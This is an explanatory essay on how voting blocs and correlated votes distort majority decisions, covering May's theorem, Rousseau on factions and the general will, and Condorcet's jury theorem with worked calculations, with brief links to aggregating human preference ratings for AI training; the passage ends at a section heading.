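# How voting blocs distort majority decisions, and what this means for aggregating human values

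## What is majority voting meant to add up, and what is a voting bloc?

In majority voting, each member of a group votes for one of two options, and the option with more votes wins. Committees, legislatures and referendums work this way. Companies that train AI systems do something related when they ask many people which of two answers is better and train on the combined result.

A voting bloc is a set of voters whose votes move together. Blocs are a problem partly because they don't show up in the count. A result of 600 to 400 can come from a thousand people who each made up their own mind, or from a few dozen who did and several hundred who followed them. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought factions could spoil a popular vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the modern field that studies voting rules, called social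 choice theory, began with two Frenchmen of the same century, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda.

### Wants and judgments

A vote can express a preference (I want this) or a judgment (I think this is true, or best for everybody). *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (Kendall and Matsusaka, 2025) uses the example of a ballot measure that would raise property taxes to pay for flood levees. A homeowner on a hill might vote no because she would pay the tax but floods wouldn't reach her. Her neighbour might cast an identical ballot because he thinks the levees won't hold.

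In *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit describe two rival ideals of what a vote should be. Under the preference ideal, you vote for whatever you would choose if the decision were yours alone, private interests included. Under the judgement ideal, you vote for what you think is best for all, giving no extra weight to yourself or the people close to you. John Stuart Mill held a severe form of the judgement ideal and compared the voter to a juror, whose personal wishes have no place in the verdict. The difference between preferences and judgements is easiest to see when people disagree. If you want a park and I want a car park, neither of us is mistaken, but if you think a defendant is guilty and I think he is innocent, one of us must be wrong.

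When votes report preferences, the majority decision leaves fewer people on the losing side. This is a merit, but a limited one, because a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. When votes report judgments, the majority decision is more like an estimate of the right answer. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their errors independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

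Blocs distort counts of preferences and counts of judgments in different ways. If a hundred farmers vote for a farm subsidy because they all want it, the vote records their preferences accurately. It goes wrong only if some of them vote against what they want because the group has decided for them. A count of judgments can mislead even when everyone votes sincerely. If a hundred people all took their view of a trial from one newspaper, their votes contain little more evidence than the newspaper did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the extreme case, where everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the crowd is no more reliable than a handful of independent people.

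Real voters seem to do both at once. Kendall and Matsusaka studied 168 California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020 and estimated that 74 percent of voters put substantial weight on the common good. In their model, each voter has an ideological position and also receives some imperfect information about whether a measure would benefit everyone. If votes move together more than ideology can explain, the model attributes the excess to that shared information. To separate ideology from information, they have to assume that proposals near the political centre are more common than extreme ones, which they admit they cannot test. The finding held up under several checks, including one that let members of the same party receive similar information. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution, but these results make it hard to conclude that voters care only about themselves.

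Vote totals are harder to interpret when voters have different motives. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave an example in 1994, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells. Suppose 40 percent of voters would gain from option A and 60 percent from option B. Everyone in the A group votes for their own interest, while everyone in the B group votes for what they think is best for all. If a fifth of each group thinks A is best for all, A gets 40 percent from the first group and 12 percent from the second. It wins with 52 percent, even though it is against most people's interest and only 20 percent of the population believes it serves the common good. Selfish and conscientious voters are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the example shows that a majority vote doesn't guarantee that most people benefit from the winning option or think it best for all.

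### May's theorem

Why use majority rule at all? For a choice between two options, the best-known answer comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets certain modest-looking conditions. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result (possibly a tie) for every possible combination of votes.
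- Anonymity: if any voters trade ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches to the other option, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and any such move breaks a tie.

Many familiar rules fail one of these conditions. Shareholders' meetings give some people more votes than others, which violates anonymity. A two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo violates neutrality because it favours keeping it. If either option needs two thirds of the vote to win, a single voter changing sides usually won't break a deadlock, which violates positive responsiveness.

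Anonymity matters most for what follows. It means that the result depends only on how many ballots each side has, not on who cast them or why. May remarked that this condition was more usually called equality, but Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Equitable Voting Rules* that a rule can treat voters equally without being anonymous. Suppose nine voters are divided into three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives then decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 want policy A, voters 6 to 9 want policy B, and A wins two counties to one. If voter 5, in the second county, trades ballots with voter 9, in the third, there are still five votes for A and four for B, but B now carries two counties and wins. The rule is therefore not anonymous, even though no voter has a privileged position and every county works the same way.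 In larger systems of this kind, the winning side can have well under half the votes.

Anonymity protects people from having their votes discounted because of who they are. But it also means that five ballots from people who studied a question separately count the same as five ballots from people who all copied the same neighbour. You could give the copied ballots less weight, but then it would matter whose ballots they were, and the rule would no longer be anonymous.

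The conditions in May's theorem concern only the step from ballots to result. In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, Miller (2015) distinguishes what voters prefer from what they put on their ballots. Theorists often assume for convenience that the two match. If they don't, a rule can meet all of May's conditions and still produce a result that most people oppose.

### More than two options

With three or more options, the natural extension of majority rule is to compare them two at a time. An option that beats every other option in these head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner. There may not be one. Suppose three councillors rank three ways to spend the town's money:

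| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | park | library | road |
| Ben | library | road | park |
| Carla | road | park | library |

A majority prefers the park to the library (Ana and Carla), the library to the road (Ana and Ben), and the road to the park (Ben and Carla). This is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the council picks, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative. Each councillor's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined.

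The cycle disappears if Carla ranks the library second and the park third. The library then beats each rival by two votes to one, which makes it the Condorcet winner, even though only Ben put it first.

How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings relate to one another. If every possible set of rankings were equally likely, majority voting in large electorates would often produce cycles, and more often as the number of options grew. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

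Three different pairs of councillors also formed the three majorities in the cycle. Miller points out that "the majority" refers to a single group only when there is one question with two options. If voters decide two unrelated questions by bare majorities, the people who win both times may be barely more than a quarter of the electorate. Most people win some votes and lose others. But when the same people vote together on question after question, "the majority" can become a fixed set of people.

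### Three things people call a bloc

Two votes are statistically independent if learning one doesn't help you guess the other, as with two coin tosses, and correlated if it does. Two good jurors will tend to agree simply because both tend to be right, so Condorcet's result requires independence given the truth. This means that once you know whether the defendant did it, learning one juror's vote doesn't help you guess the other's. The condition fails if both jurors trusted the same mistaken witness.

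People can vote alike because they happen to agree. Retired people, for example, may vote the same way on pensions without ever discussing it, because they have similar interests. This kind of bloc is only a pattern in the votes, and each person still votes for what they want.

Votes can also move together because the same thing influenced all the voters, such as a broadcast, a shared textbook or a persuasive friend, even if the voters have never met. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, argue that what it means for opinions to be independent depends on what causes them, including evidence that everyone can see. The slides *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* separate common causes that bear on the question, such as a forensic report that the whole jury reads, from those that don't, such as a stifling courtroom that makes the jurors impatient. Either kind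 can push the votes in the same direction, and the report can do so even when it is wrong.

Finally, people can agree to vote as one. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) reserves the word "bloc" for this case and uses "coalition" for any set of voters, including people who never vote alike. One voter can create a bloc by taking over other people's votes, as when a shareholder buys up shares. Voters can also form one by consent, and then they need a rule for deciding how the bloc will vote. Under the most common rule, which *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) assumes, the members take a majority vote among themselves and all their votes go to the winner. The distinctive feature of such a binding bloc is that some members may end up voting for something they oppose.

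These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. For years many scholars of the US Congress treated members of a party voting together as evidence of party discipline. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel objected that people who join the same party probably agreed to begin with. *Coalitions* (Humphreys, 2008) takes up the point, arguing that correlated actions do not show that a group is acting as a group. Better evidence would be members going against their own preferences and with the party's goals. In *Where's the Party?*, Krehbiel (1993) looked for party effects of this sort in the 99th Congress, in the make-up of standing committees and in the choice of the members who negotiate final bills between the two chambers. After controlling for preferences, he rarely found a significant one. A record of voting together is therefore weak evidence that a party binds its members, though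 a study of one Congress and two kinds of decision does not prove that parties never do.

### Three people out of nine

Nine people vote on a proposal that three support and six oppose. If everyone votes as they wish, it fails six to three.

Now suppose that five of the nine, including all three supporters, form a binding bloc. They vote among themselves beforehand, and the proposal wins three to two. The two who lost keep their promise and vote yes with the others. In the full vote the proposal passes five to four, although only three of the nine wanted it.

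The final vote was counted correctly and met all of May's conditions, but two people had cast ballots that didn't match their wishes. If one supporter in the bloc swaps places with an opponent outside it, there are still three supporters and six opponents. But the bloc now rejects the proposal by three to two, all five members vote no, and the proposal fails by eight votes to one. The result is therefore not anonymous with respect to people's wishes, because it depends on which people want the proposal as well as how many.

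The same five-to-four result could have come about in other ways. If five people had wanted the proposal, the result would have been an accurate count of what the group wanted. Or suppose the question was whether a bridge is safe, and five people said yes after reading the same engineer's report. Then nobody voted against their own view, but the five votes might provide little more evidence than the report alone.

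Five out of nine is a majority, so the other four could not have changed the outcome however they voted. But a bloc can also decide the outcome without being a majority. Eguia (2006), in *Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties*, imagines a chamber of 100 members where a bill needs 51 votes. The 50 liberals support every bill, the 20 conservatives oppose every bill, and 10 of the 30 moderates support any given one, so each bill passes with 60 votes. Then all the moderates and 10 of the conservatives form a binding bloc of 40. Inside the bloc every bill loses by 30 votes to 10, so the 10 moderates who favour it have to vote against it in the chamber. Only the 50 liberals now vote for the bill, and it fails by one vote.

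## What did Rousseau claim about small differences and factions?

In *The Social Contract* (1762), his book about what could make political authority legitimate, Rousseau gave an early account of how blocs distort a vote. Most of the account is in one short chapter of Book II, *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, where he describes a vote as a kind of sum. Readers still disagree about what he was adding up.

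### The sum and how it goes wrong

Rousseau distinguishes the will of all from the general will. The will of all is the total of what individuals want for themselves. The general will is what the citizens will as a body, and it aims only at their common interest. Rousseau thinks the general will is always right, but that the people can still make wrong decisions, because they want their own good and often fail to see what it is.

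Rousseau writes that if we remove from everyone's individual wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the sum of the remaining differences is the general will. He claims that if citizens have enough information and don't communicate with one another, their small differences will always add up to the general will.

Rousseau gives no worked example, so here is an invented one. Suppose a hundred villagers are deciding whether to repair a bridge. The repair is worth 20 francs to each of them, but it also brings private gains and losses, as when the carter gains trade and the ferryman loses it. If these private stakes are spread evenly from a loss of about 50 francs to a gain of about 50, they add up to zero across the village, leaving only the common benefit of 2,000 francs. Even if every villager votes selfishly, the repair passes by 70 votes to 30, because only the 30 with private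 losses above 20 francs end up worse off.

This works because the private stakes are neatly balanced. If 60 villagers each had a private loss of 30 francs and the other 40 each had a private gain of 45, the stakes would still add up to zero and the village would still be 2,000 francs better off. But the repair would lose 60 to 40. Rousseau doesn't explain why people's interests should balance so neatly.

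Rousseau next considers factions, or "partial associations". A faction's will is general in relation to its own members but particular, or private, in relation to the state. Once factions form, there are "no longer as many votes as there are men", only as many as there are associations. The differences are fewer, and their total is less general. Finally, when one association outweighs all the others, only "a single difference" remains, with nothing to add it to, and the opinion that wins is a private one.

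The same thing can happen in the village. In the example with evenly spread stakes, the 51 villagers with the least to gain from the repair might agree to all vote the way most of them prefer. Thirty of them oppose it and 21 favour it, so all 51 would vote no, and the repair would now fail however the other 49 voted.

### What Rousseau thought a vote was

The villagers all voted for themselves, which Rousseau didn't want citizens to do. In a later chapter, *Voting*, he says that when someone proposes a law, the assembly must decide whether it conforms to the general will, which isn't exactly the same as whether the assembly approves of it. Each citizen's vote is an opinion on that question, so a citizen who loses the vote has made a mistake about the general will. Rousseau adds that if the mistaken opinion had won, the citizen would have got something contrary to their own real will, and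 would not have been free.

Rousseau adds that all this holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will. Once it loses them, there is no liberty whichever side you take. He also says that the more serious the question, the closer to unanimity the vote should be, while an urgent decision can pass by a majority of one.

The chapter before it, *That the General Will Is Indestructible*, describes how citizens come to vote badly. Rousseau's example is a man who sells his vote. Rousseau thinks the man still has the general will in him but evades it by answering a different question from the one he was asked. The assembly asked whether a measure was good for the state, and he answers that it is good for a certain person or party.

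Book II seems to describe a sum of private interests, while Book IV seems to describe a count of opinions about the common interest. Any interpretation of the "pluses and minuses" has to account for both descriptions.

### Attempts to make sense of the sum

The political theorist John Plamenatz called the passage "sheer nonsense" in 1963, but the French philosopher Alexis Philonenko thought it made sense as a piece of calculus. Mathematicians of Rousseau's time could treat a curve as a chain of tiny straight lines. Each line differs slightly from the curve, but the errors cancel out as the lines become infinitely short and numerous.

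Dobrescu (2010), in *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale*, works this out in detail by representing citizens as points along a curve, with the height of each point showing that person's interest. A short line joins each citizen to the next and represents the difference between them. Together the lines make up the length of the curve, which Dobrescu identifies with the general will. When two factions form, everyone in a faction moves to the same height, so the differences of interest inside each faction disappear and one long line between the two groups replaces them.

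This reading stays closer to Rousseau's vocabulary than any other. His French refers to a "large number of small differences", which sounds even more like calculus than the English translation's "grand total". But as Dobrescu recognises, an ordinary yes-or-no vote also sorts people into two camps, so it flattens their differences just as factions do. On this reading, citizens would therefore have to do something other than vote.

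Dobrescu finds a hint in one of Rousseau's footnotes, which quotes the Marquis d'Argenson's remark that two interests come to agree by opposing a third. Two citizens could find common ground against a third. One of them could then carry it into an agreement with the third against a fourth, and so on through the whole community. The idea is ingenious, but Rousseau says plainly in *Voting* that you find the general will by counting votes.

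The length of a curve is also a strange measure of the common interest. Dobrescu's formula multiplies the average individual interest by the ratio between the curve's length and the length of its base. If people's interests move further apart while the average stays the same, the curve gets longer, so the formula gives a larger general interest.

In 1965, W. G. Runciman and Amartya Sen instead treated the problem as a game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but if everyone is selfish, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, each villager might prefer to let the others pay for the bridge, but if they all act on that preference, there is no bridge. On this reading, the will of all is the selfish outcome, and the general will is the cooperative outcome that everyone would prefer.

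The prisoner's dilemma reading gives a very good description of the man who sells his vote. Rousseau says that this man wants the common good as much as anyone, for his own sake, but that his share of the public harm seems tiny to him beside what he stands to gain. The reading is less good at explaining Rousseau's sum, in which pluses and minuses cancel. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone is privately tempted to do the same thing, so there are no pluses to set against the minuses. Dobrescu similarly complains that game readings keep the cancelling only as a metaphor for a good collective choice.

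The game reading also leaves unclear why selfish groups should be worse than selfish individuals. Reis (2022) suggests in *Cooperação, competição e o processo legislativo* that this is because competition between groups tends to strengthen cooperation within each group but weaken it in society as a whole. People who began by disagreeing about how to reach the common good can end up disagreeing about what it is. This is a plausible reason for Rousseau to have feared factions, but it draws on modern research about group conflict and doesn't explain his arithmetic.

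### Votes as evidence, and Estlund's objection

Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, treat votes as evidence. They attribute three beliefs to Rousseau: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it when citizens honestly try to identify it. Condorcet's theorem about majorities rests on similar ideas, although he published it 23 years after *The Social Contract*. On Grofman and Feld's reading, a thousand citizens who each follow one of four faction leaders supply only four opinions.

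This fits *Voting* well, since the citizen on the losing side there has simply made an error. It also gives a clear meaning to the fall from one vote per person to one vote per association. (Not everyone looks to Condorcet for that. Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation*, connect Rousseau's worry with the way federations divide seats between their member countries.)

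In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), the philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron challenged parts of this reading, and Grofman and Feld replied. Waldron doubted that Rousseau thought ordinary citizens were right more often than wrong, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Rousseau called the people a "blind multitude" and brought in a wise lawgiver to help them.

The smaller of Estlund's two objections was that a faction needn't follow a leader. If its members settle their position by majority vote, that position might be more likely to be right than any one member's opinion, which could make up for the loss of independent votes. Grofman and Feld replied that when voters are equally good judges, it never fully makes up for that loss.

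Rousseau's larger objection was that a faction changes the question its members answer when they vote. Suppose farmers vote for a grain tax because it is good for farmers, and merchants vote against it because it is bad for merchants. Both groups may be completely right, but adding up their votes can't show whether the tax is good for the country, because nobody has given an opinion about that. Condorcet's reasoning therefore doesn't apply, however many votes there are.

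Rousseau's text supports Estlund here. Rousseau says that a faction's will is general only for its own members, and he accuses the vote-seller of the same fault, which is answering a different question from the one asked. The damage therefore goes beyond reducing the effective number of votes. It could happen even if all of a faction's members thought for themselves, as long as they were thinking about the faction. Grofman and Feld strongly agreed in their reply.

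But the changed question can't be all Rousseau had in mind, because he also thought the number of factions mattered. If each faction asks what is good for itself, a hundred factions are no closer to the right question than three. Estlund suggests in passing that people tend to lean a little towards their own interest when they vote, and that in a large electorate many others lean the opposite way, which offsets the bias. This correction fails when there are only a few big factions.

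That may be the best available account of the "pluses and minuses". On this account, votes are opinions about the common good, as Book IV requires, but private interests still influence them and cancel out, as Book II requires. It has the same weakness as the village example, since nothing guarantees that the leanings will balance.

### Could the majority be wrong?

Votes can be evidence only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on them. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) denies that Rousseau had such an answer in mind. On this view, the majority's opinion makes the general will what it is, just as the final score determines who won a football match rather than providing evidence of it. If there is no standard apart from the majority's opinion, Condorcet's theorem can't be used to work out how likely the majority is to be right.

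Rousseau gives some support to the view that whatever the majority chooses becomes the general will, because he seems to infer the losing citizen's mistake from the vote count alone. But he also says that the people's decisions are not always correct. In *That the General Will Is Indestructible* he describes a decaying state that passes unjust decrees for private ends and calls them laws, while the general will stays "constant, unalterable and pure". It is hard to see how he could say this if he held that view.

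A more modest version of the view would avoid the difficulty. Perhaps the majority's decision settles what the general will is only when the citizens are well informed and free of factions. Factions would then be harmful because they destroy the conditions that give a majority its authority, whether or not they make voters less accurate. Oprea (2019), in *Pluralism and the General Will*, points out that factions are a problem on either view. If the general will is whatever the people properly decide, we need to know which procedures are proper, and if it is a fact for the people to discover, we need procedures that will discover it.

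### Did Rousseau want to ban discussion?

Rousseau's condition that citizens have "no communication" sounds like a ban on political debate. The political philosopher Michael Walzer took it that way and rejected it as impractical, because citizens can't become informed unless somebody talks to them.

Estlund and Waldron both think a milder interpretation is possible. Estlund points out that Rousseau says informed citizens who didn't communicate would always find the general will, which doesn't imply that citizens who do communicate will miss it. He also thinks the real danger is that people will defer to someone else's judgment. Not communicating would prevent that, but a habit of thinking for themselves might too.

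Waldron notes that Rousseau turns to intrigues and factions in the next sentence, so "communication" might mean scheming rather than open debate. He also notes that Rousseau wanted the people to assemble in one place. If discussion were dangerous or pointless, officials could have collected the votes door to door. Rousseau's *Letters from the Mountain* (1764) also supports this reading, since it describes a procedure in which people state their views and give reasons before they vote. At the end of *That the General Will Is Indestructible*, Rousseau remarks that governments are always careful to reserve for their own members the right to make and discuss proposals, which sounds like a complaint.

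Rousseau is warier of debate in other passages. In *Voting* he treats long debates and tumult as signs that private interests are taking over, and in the chapter on factions he wants each citizen to "think only his own thoughts". Reis suggests that the ban may apply only to the moment of voting, like a secret ballot, with public debate allowed beforehand. Rousseau doesn't say this in the chapter, but it would fit most of what he says elsewhere.

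Waldron argues that discussion needn't spoil votes as evidence. If I vote for something just because you are voting for it, my vote isn't independent of yours, but if your argument convinces me, I am still using my own judgment, even though you helped to shape it. This distinction is useful, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument can still mislead many listeners without any of them deferring. Grofman and Feld saw only limited evidence that discussion improved decisions beyond what a group gains just by counting many votes.

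### Rousseau's two remedies

Rousseau would prefer a state with no partial associations, and he credits Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, with achieving this. If associations do exist, he wants as many as possible, roughly equal in size and power. His examples are Solon of Athens and two early kings of Rome, Numa and Servius. In a footnote, he quotes Machiavelli as saying that divisions can be good for a republic as long as they don't produce sects and parties.

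Oprea argues that these remedies amount to two models, and that scholars have paid too much attention to the Spartan one. Sparta avoided factions by controlling nearly all of life. The state raised the children, and adults ate and trained together every day. Citizens had time for this because enslaved Helots did the work. Sparta was also tiny, with between 4,500 and 9,000 citizens according to ancient estimates. Rousseau admired the results, but he called the education system "monstrous in its perfection".

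Sparta is also an awkward model for anyone who thinks of votes as evidence. People whom the state has trained from birth to think alike will tend to make the same mistakes, so even without factions, there would be few small differences left to cancel. Rousseau raises a similar difficulty in his footnote on d'Argenson, where he says that without different interests people would hardly notice the common interest.

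The Roman model assumes that people will differ and is meant to stop any one group from dominating. Early Rome had three tribes based on descent, and one, the Luceres, kept growing as newcomers joined it. Servius replaced them with tribes based on where people lived and forbade anyone to move from one to another. Rome eventually had 35 such tribes, four in the city and 31 in the countryside. Neighbours may have quite different interests, so a tribe of this sort is a voting unit but not necessarily a faction.

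Servius's other reform, which divided the citizens by wealth into 193 voting units called centuries, was much less equal. The richest class had 98 centuries, a majority, while the poorest class had one, although it contained more than half the population. Rousseau declined to say whether this was good or bad in itself. He thought rich plebeians would keep the patricians, the hereditary nobility, from controlling the richest class. He also pointed to the censors, officials who could move a citizen into a different group and who sometimes placed people among the poor as punishment for showing off their wealth.

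Oprea thinks this brings Rousseau closer to James Madison than most readers suppose. Madison later hoped that many competing interests would protect the United States from faction. But the Roman system depended heavily on the censors' honesty. In time they let most citizens enrol in whichever tribe they liked, and Oprea notes that members of the same faction could then choose their tribes strategically.

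## How much accuracy does a crowd lose when its members vote together?

Grofman and Feld read Rousseau as treating votes as evidence about the common good. On that reading, a faction does harm by leaving fewer separate opinions to count. Condorcet's jury theorem can be used to calculate this harm. It assumes that a question has two answers, one of them correct, and that every voter is trying to find the correct one. The calculations therefore don't cover Estlund's worry that faction members answer a different question.

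### Condorcet's theorem

A voter's competence, p, is the probability that they pick the correct answer. Suppose n people vote, all with the same competence, and they make their errors independently. Let n be odd, so that there are no ties. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The probability of a correct majority, P, is the sum of these terms for every k above half of n:

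P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If three voters decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, if independent voters all have the same chance of being right and it is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100 percent as the group grows.

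The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. With more tosses, the share that are correct tends to get closer to p, the chance that a single toss is correct, and is less likely to end up below half. When p is 0.55, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 63 percent of the time, among 101 about 84 percent, and among 1,001 about 99.9 percent. Of the 1,001 voters, about 550 are right on average, 50 more than a majority needs. The standard deviation is only about 16 votes, so a shortfall of 50 is very rare.

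Suppose the same 1,001 people are split into seven blocs of 143, and each bloc copies one leader. The leaders judge independently and have the same competence as everybody else, 0.55. The correct answer now wins only about 61 percent of the time, because it needs the votes of at least four leaders. On average, 550 people still vote correctly, about 50 more than a majority requires. But each leader's mistake now changes 143 votes, so the number of correct votes typically differs from its average by about 188, far more than that margin of 50.

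Copying better judges would help, though less than you might expect. If seven leaders were each right 80 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 97 percent of the time. Each leader would need to be right about 93 percent of the time for the group to match the 1,001 ordinary people voting separately.

### The effective number of votes

Most people who influence one another don't copy each other exactly. To measure this partial influence, we can score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correlation r between two voters' scores is 0 if they make errors independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

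The share of correct votes is the average of these scores. Its variance measures how far it tends to stray from its expected value. If v is the variance of one score, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the variance is larger, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent votes would have the same variance if

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of votes. For 1,000 votes with r = 0.1, it is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about ten. Adding more voters of the same kind barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. A million votes with the same correlation would still count as just under ten.

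A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to miss. Two voters with competence 0.55 agree about 50 percent of the time if they vote independently and about 55 percent of the time if r = 0.1, so you would have to watch them vote on a great many questions to notice the difference.

The formula also works for the seven blocs if r is the average correlation over all pairs of voters. Two voters have a correlation of 1 if they share a bloc and 0 if they don't, so r is the probability that a random pair shares a bloc, which is 0.142. With that value, the formula gives exactly seven independent voters. The same calculation would apply to AI models that act as raters.

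### Why the effective number is only a guide

The effective number describes the variance of an average. Using it to estimate how often a majority is right gives only an approximation, which can be far too high or far too low.

Suppose everyone in a huge electorate has a competence of 0.55, and 5 percent of them follow one leader while the rest judge independently. Among the independent voters, the correct answer leads by almost exactly 10 percentage points, which is 9.5 percent of the whole electorate. The bloc is too small to overturn that lead, so the majority is almost certain to be right. But if the leader has 10 percent of the electorate, the independent voters' lead is only 9 percent, and the leader decides the outcome. The majority is then right 55 percent of the time, as often as the leader. The effective number in this second case is about 100, but 100 independent voters would be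 right about 84 percent of the time.

*Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) shows that correlation between votes can lower or raise a majority's accuracy even in a group of three. Suppose three jurors are each right 75 percent of the time and every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.2. If their votes were independent, the majority would be right 84.4 percent of the time. With the correlation, it could be right anywhere from 70 to 90 percent of the time.

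The difference depends on how the jurors' mistakes overlap. At the upper end, either one juror is wrong alone, which leaves the majority right, or all three are wrong at once, which happens 10 percent of the time. At the lower end, all three are never wrong together, but exactly two are wrong 30 percent of the time, which makes the majority wrong. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. A full description also requires the correlations among larger groups of voters, and the number of these grows very quickly with the size of the jury. A jury of nine has 502 correlations, counting pairs and all larger groups.

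Any single figure for the accuracy lost to correlation therefore depends on an assumption about the missing information. If you assume no correlations beyond the pairwise ones, the three jurors are right 78.8 percent of the time. Kaniovski proves that under this assumption, positive correlation always makes a jury of equally competent members less accurate. If you instead choose the pattern of votes closest to independence (by squared differences), accuracy stays at 84.4 percent whatever the correlation. This second result requires equally competent jurors and simple majority rule. It means that you can't infer a loss of accuracy from pairwise correlations alone, though correlation can still cause one.

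Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, assume that only pairwise correlations matter. Under their formula, three jurors with competence 0.6 and correlation 0.25 are right 61.2 percent of the time. Five such jurors are right 59.6 percent of the time, slightly less than the 60 percent for a single juror. Condorcet's conclusion that a larger jury is better can therefore fail for small groups.

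They also model jurors who learn over time while their judgments grow more alike. With their baseline settings, juries of three or five end up less accurate than one person learning alone, while juries of seven or more can end up more accurate. The model assumes that consensus makes people worse judges, so its results show what groupthink would do if it worked this way, but aren't evidence that it does. Their formula suits committees better than electorates because it allows only very weak correlations in large groups.

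### When everyone sees the same evidence

People can make the same mistake without a leader. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a hypothetical case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. The jurors reasonably conclude that the person must have been there. Adding more jurors wouldn't correct the mistake, because they would all rely on the same misleading evidence.

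Dietrich and List point out that shared evidence breaks the theorem's condition that votes are independent given the truth. Suppose you know the defendant is guilty, and the first ten jurors vote to acquit. You would suspect the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote to acquit as well.

In one model of jury voting, jurors' votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed. Each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the ideal interpretation of that evidence, which is the one a perfect judge would reach without knowing the truth. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach this interpretation. But the ideal interpretation is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth.

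Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90 percent of cases, and each juror interprets it ideally 60 percent of the time. A single juror is then right 58 percent of the time, including cases where misreading bad evidence gives the correct verdict. A very large jury is right 90 percent of the time, and adding more jurors cannot improve on that. The correlation between two jurors' votes is only about 0.015, which caps the effective number of votes at about 68. A majority of 68 independent voters, each right 58 percent of the time, would be right about 91 percent of the time, so the effective number is a good guide to the jury's accuracy in this example.

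Dietrich and List also prove that even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because the vote shows only which way the evidence points. If half of all defendants are guilty and the evidence is right 90 percent of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike, a defendant convicted unanimously by a million jurors would still have a 10 percent chance of being innocent.

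A crowd could avoid this limit if every voter brought new evidence, as when several doctors run separate tests on one patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably doesn't work often, because something unusual about the patient's body could distort all the test results. A secret ballot doesn't solve the problem either. It stops votes from influencing one another, but the voters may still have read the same report.

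### When a bigger crowd can still get it right

In earlier models of correlated voting, a large enough crowd could still become almost certain to decide correctly, as long as the correlations weren't too strong. Krishna Ladha proved a theorem of this kind in 1992. As Kaniovski summarises it, the theorem requires the average correlation between voters to stay below a limit that falls as the jury grows. Ladha argued that free speech should improve a society's decisions, because hearing many competing views should reduce the correlation between its voters.

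*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends Ladha's result from yes-or-no questions to many other kinds of vote. Pivato proves that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the population grows, provided that each person's vote points towards the truth on average and the average covariance between people's errors shrinks to zero. Covariance is correlation before adjusting for how much each vote varies. If the average covariance settles at a positive level, the share of correct votes keeps varying by chance however many people vote, just as the effective number never rises above 1/r.

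Whether this condition is realistic depends on how people influence one another. Pivato shows that it holds if voters share errors only with their friends and neighbours, and the average number of such contacts grows more slowly than the population. A town can become a city without each resident knowing proportionally more people, so local influence alone needn't make a large vote unreliable. A national broadcaster may violate the condition, because its audience can grow as fast as the population.

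Blocs that copy a leader are like the broadcaster. With k equal blocs, the average correlation is roughly 1/k, however large the electorate. It approaches zero only if the number of blocs keeps growing. This gives some mathematical support to Rousseau's advice that if a state must have associations, it should have many of them, of similar size.

Pivato's condition guarantees a correct majority in the long run, but it isn't necessary. The leader with 5 percent of the electorate keeps the average covariance above zero forever, yet the majority still becomes almost certain to be right. The condition also allows for errors that offset one another, as might happen with opposing parties if one tends to be wrong when the other is right. Pivato counts this as a possible advantage of factions, but adds that the shared errors inside each party might outweigh it.

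### Factions that vote among themselves

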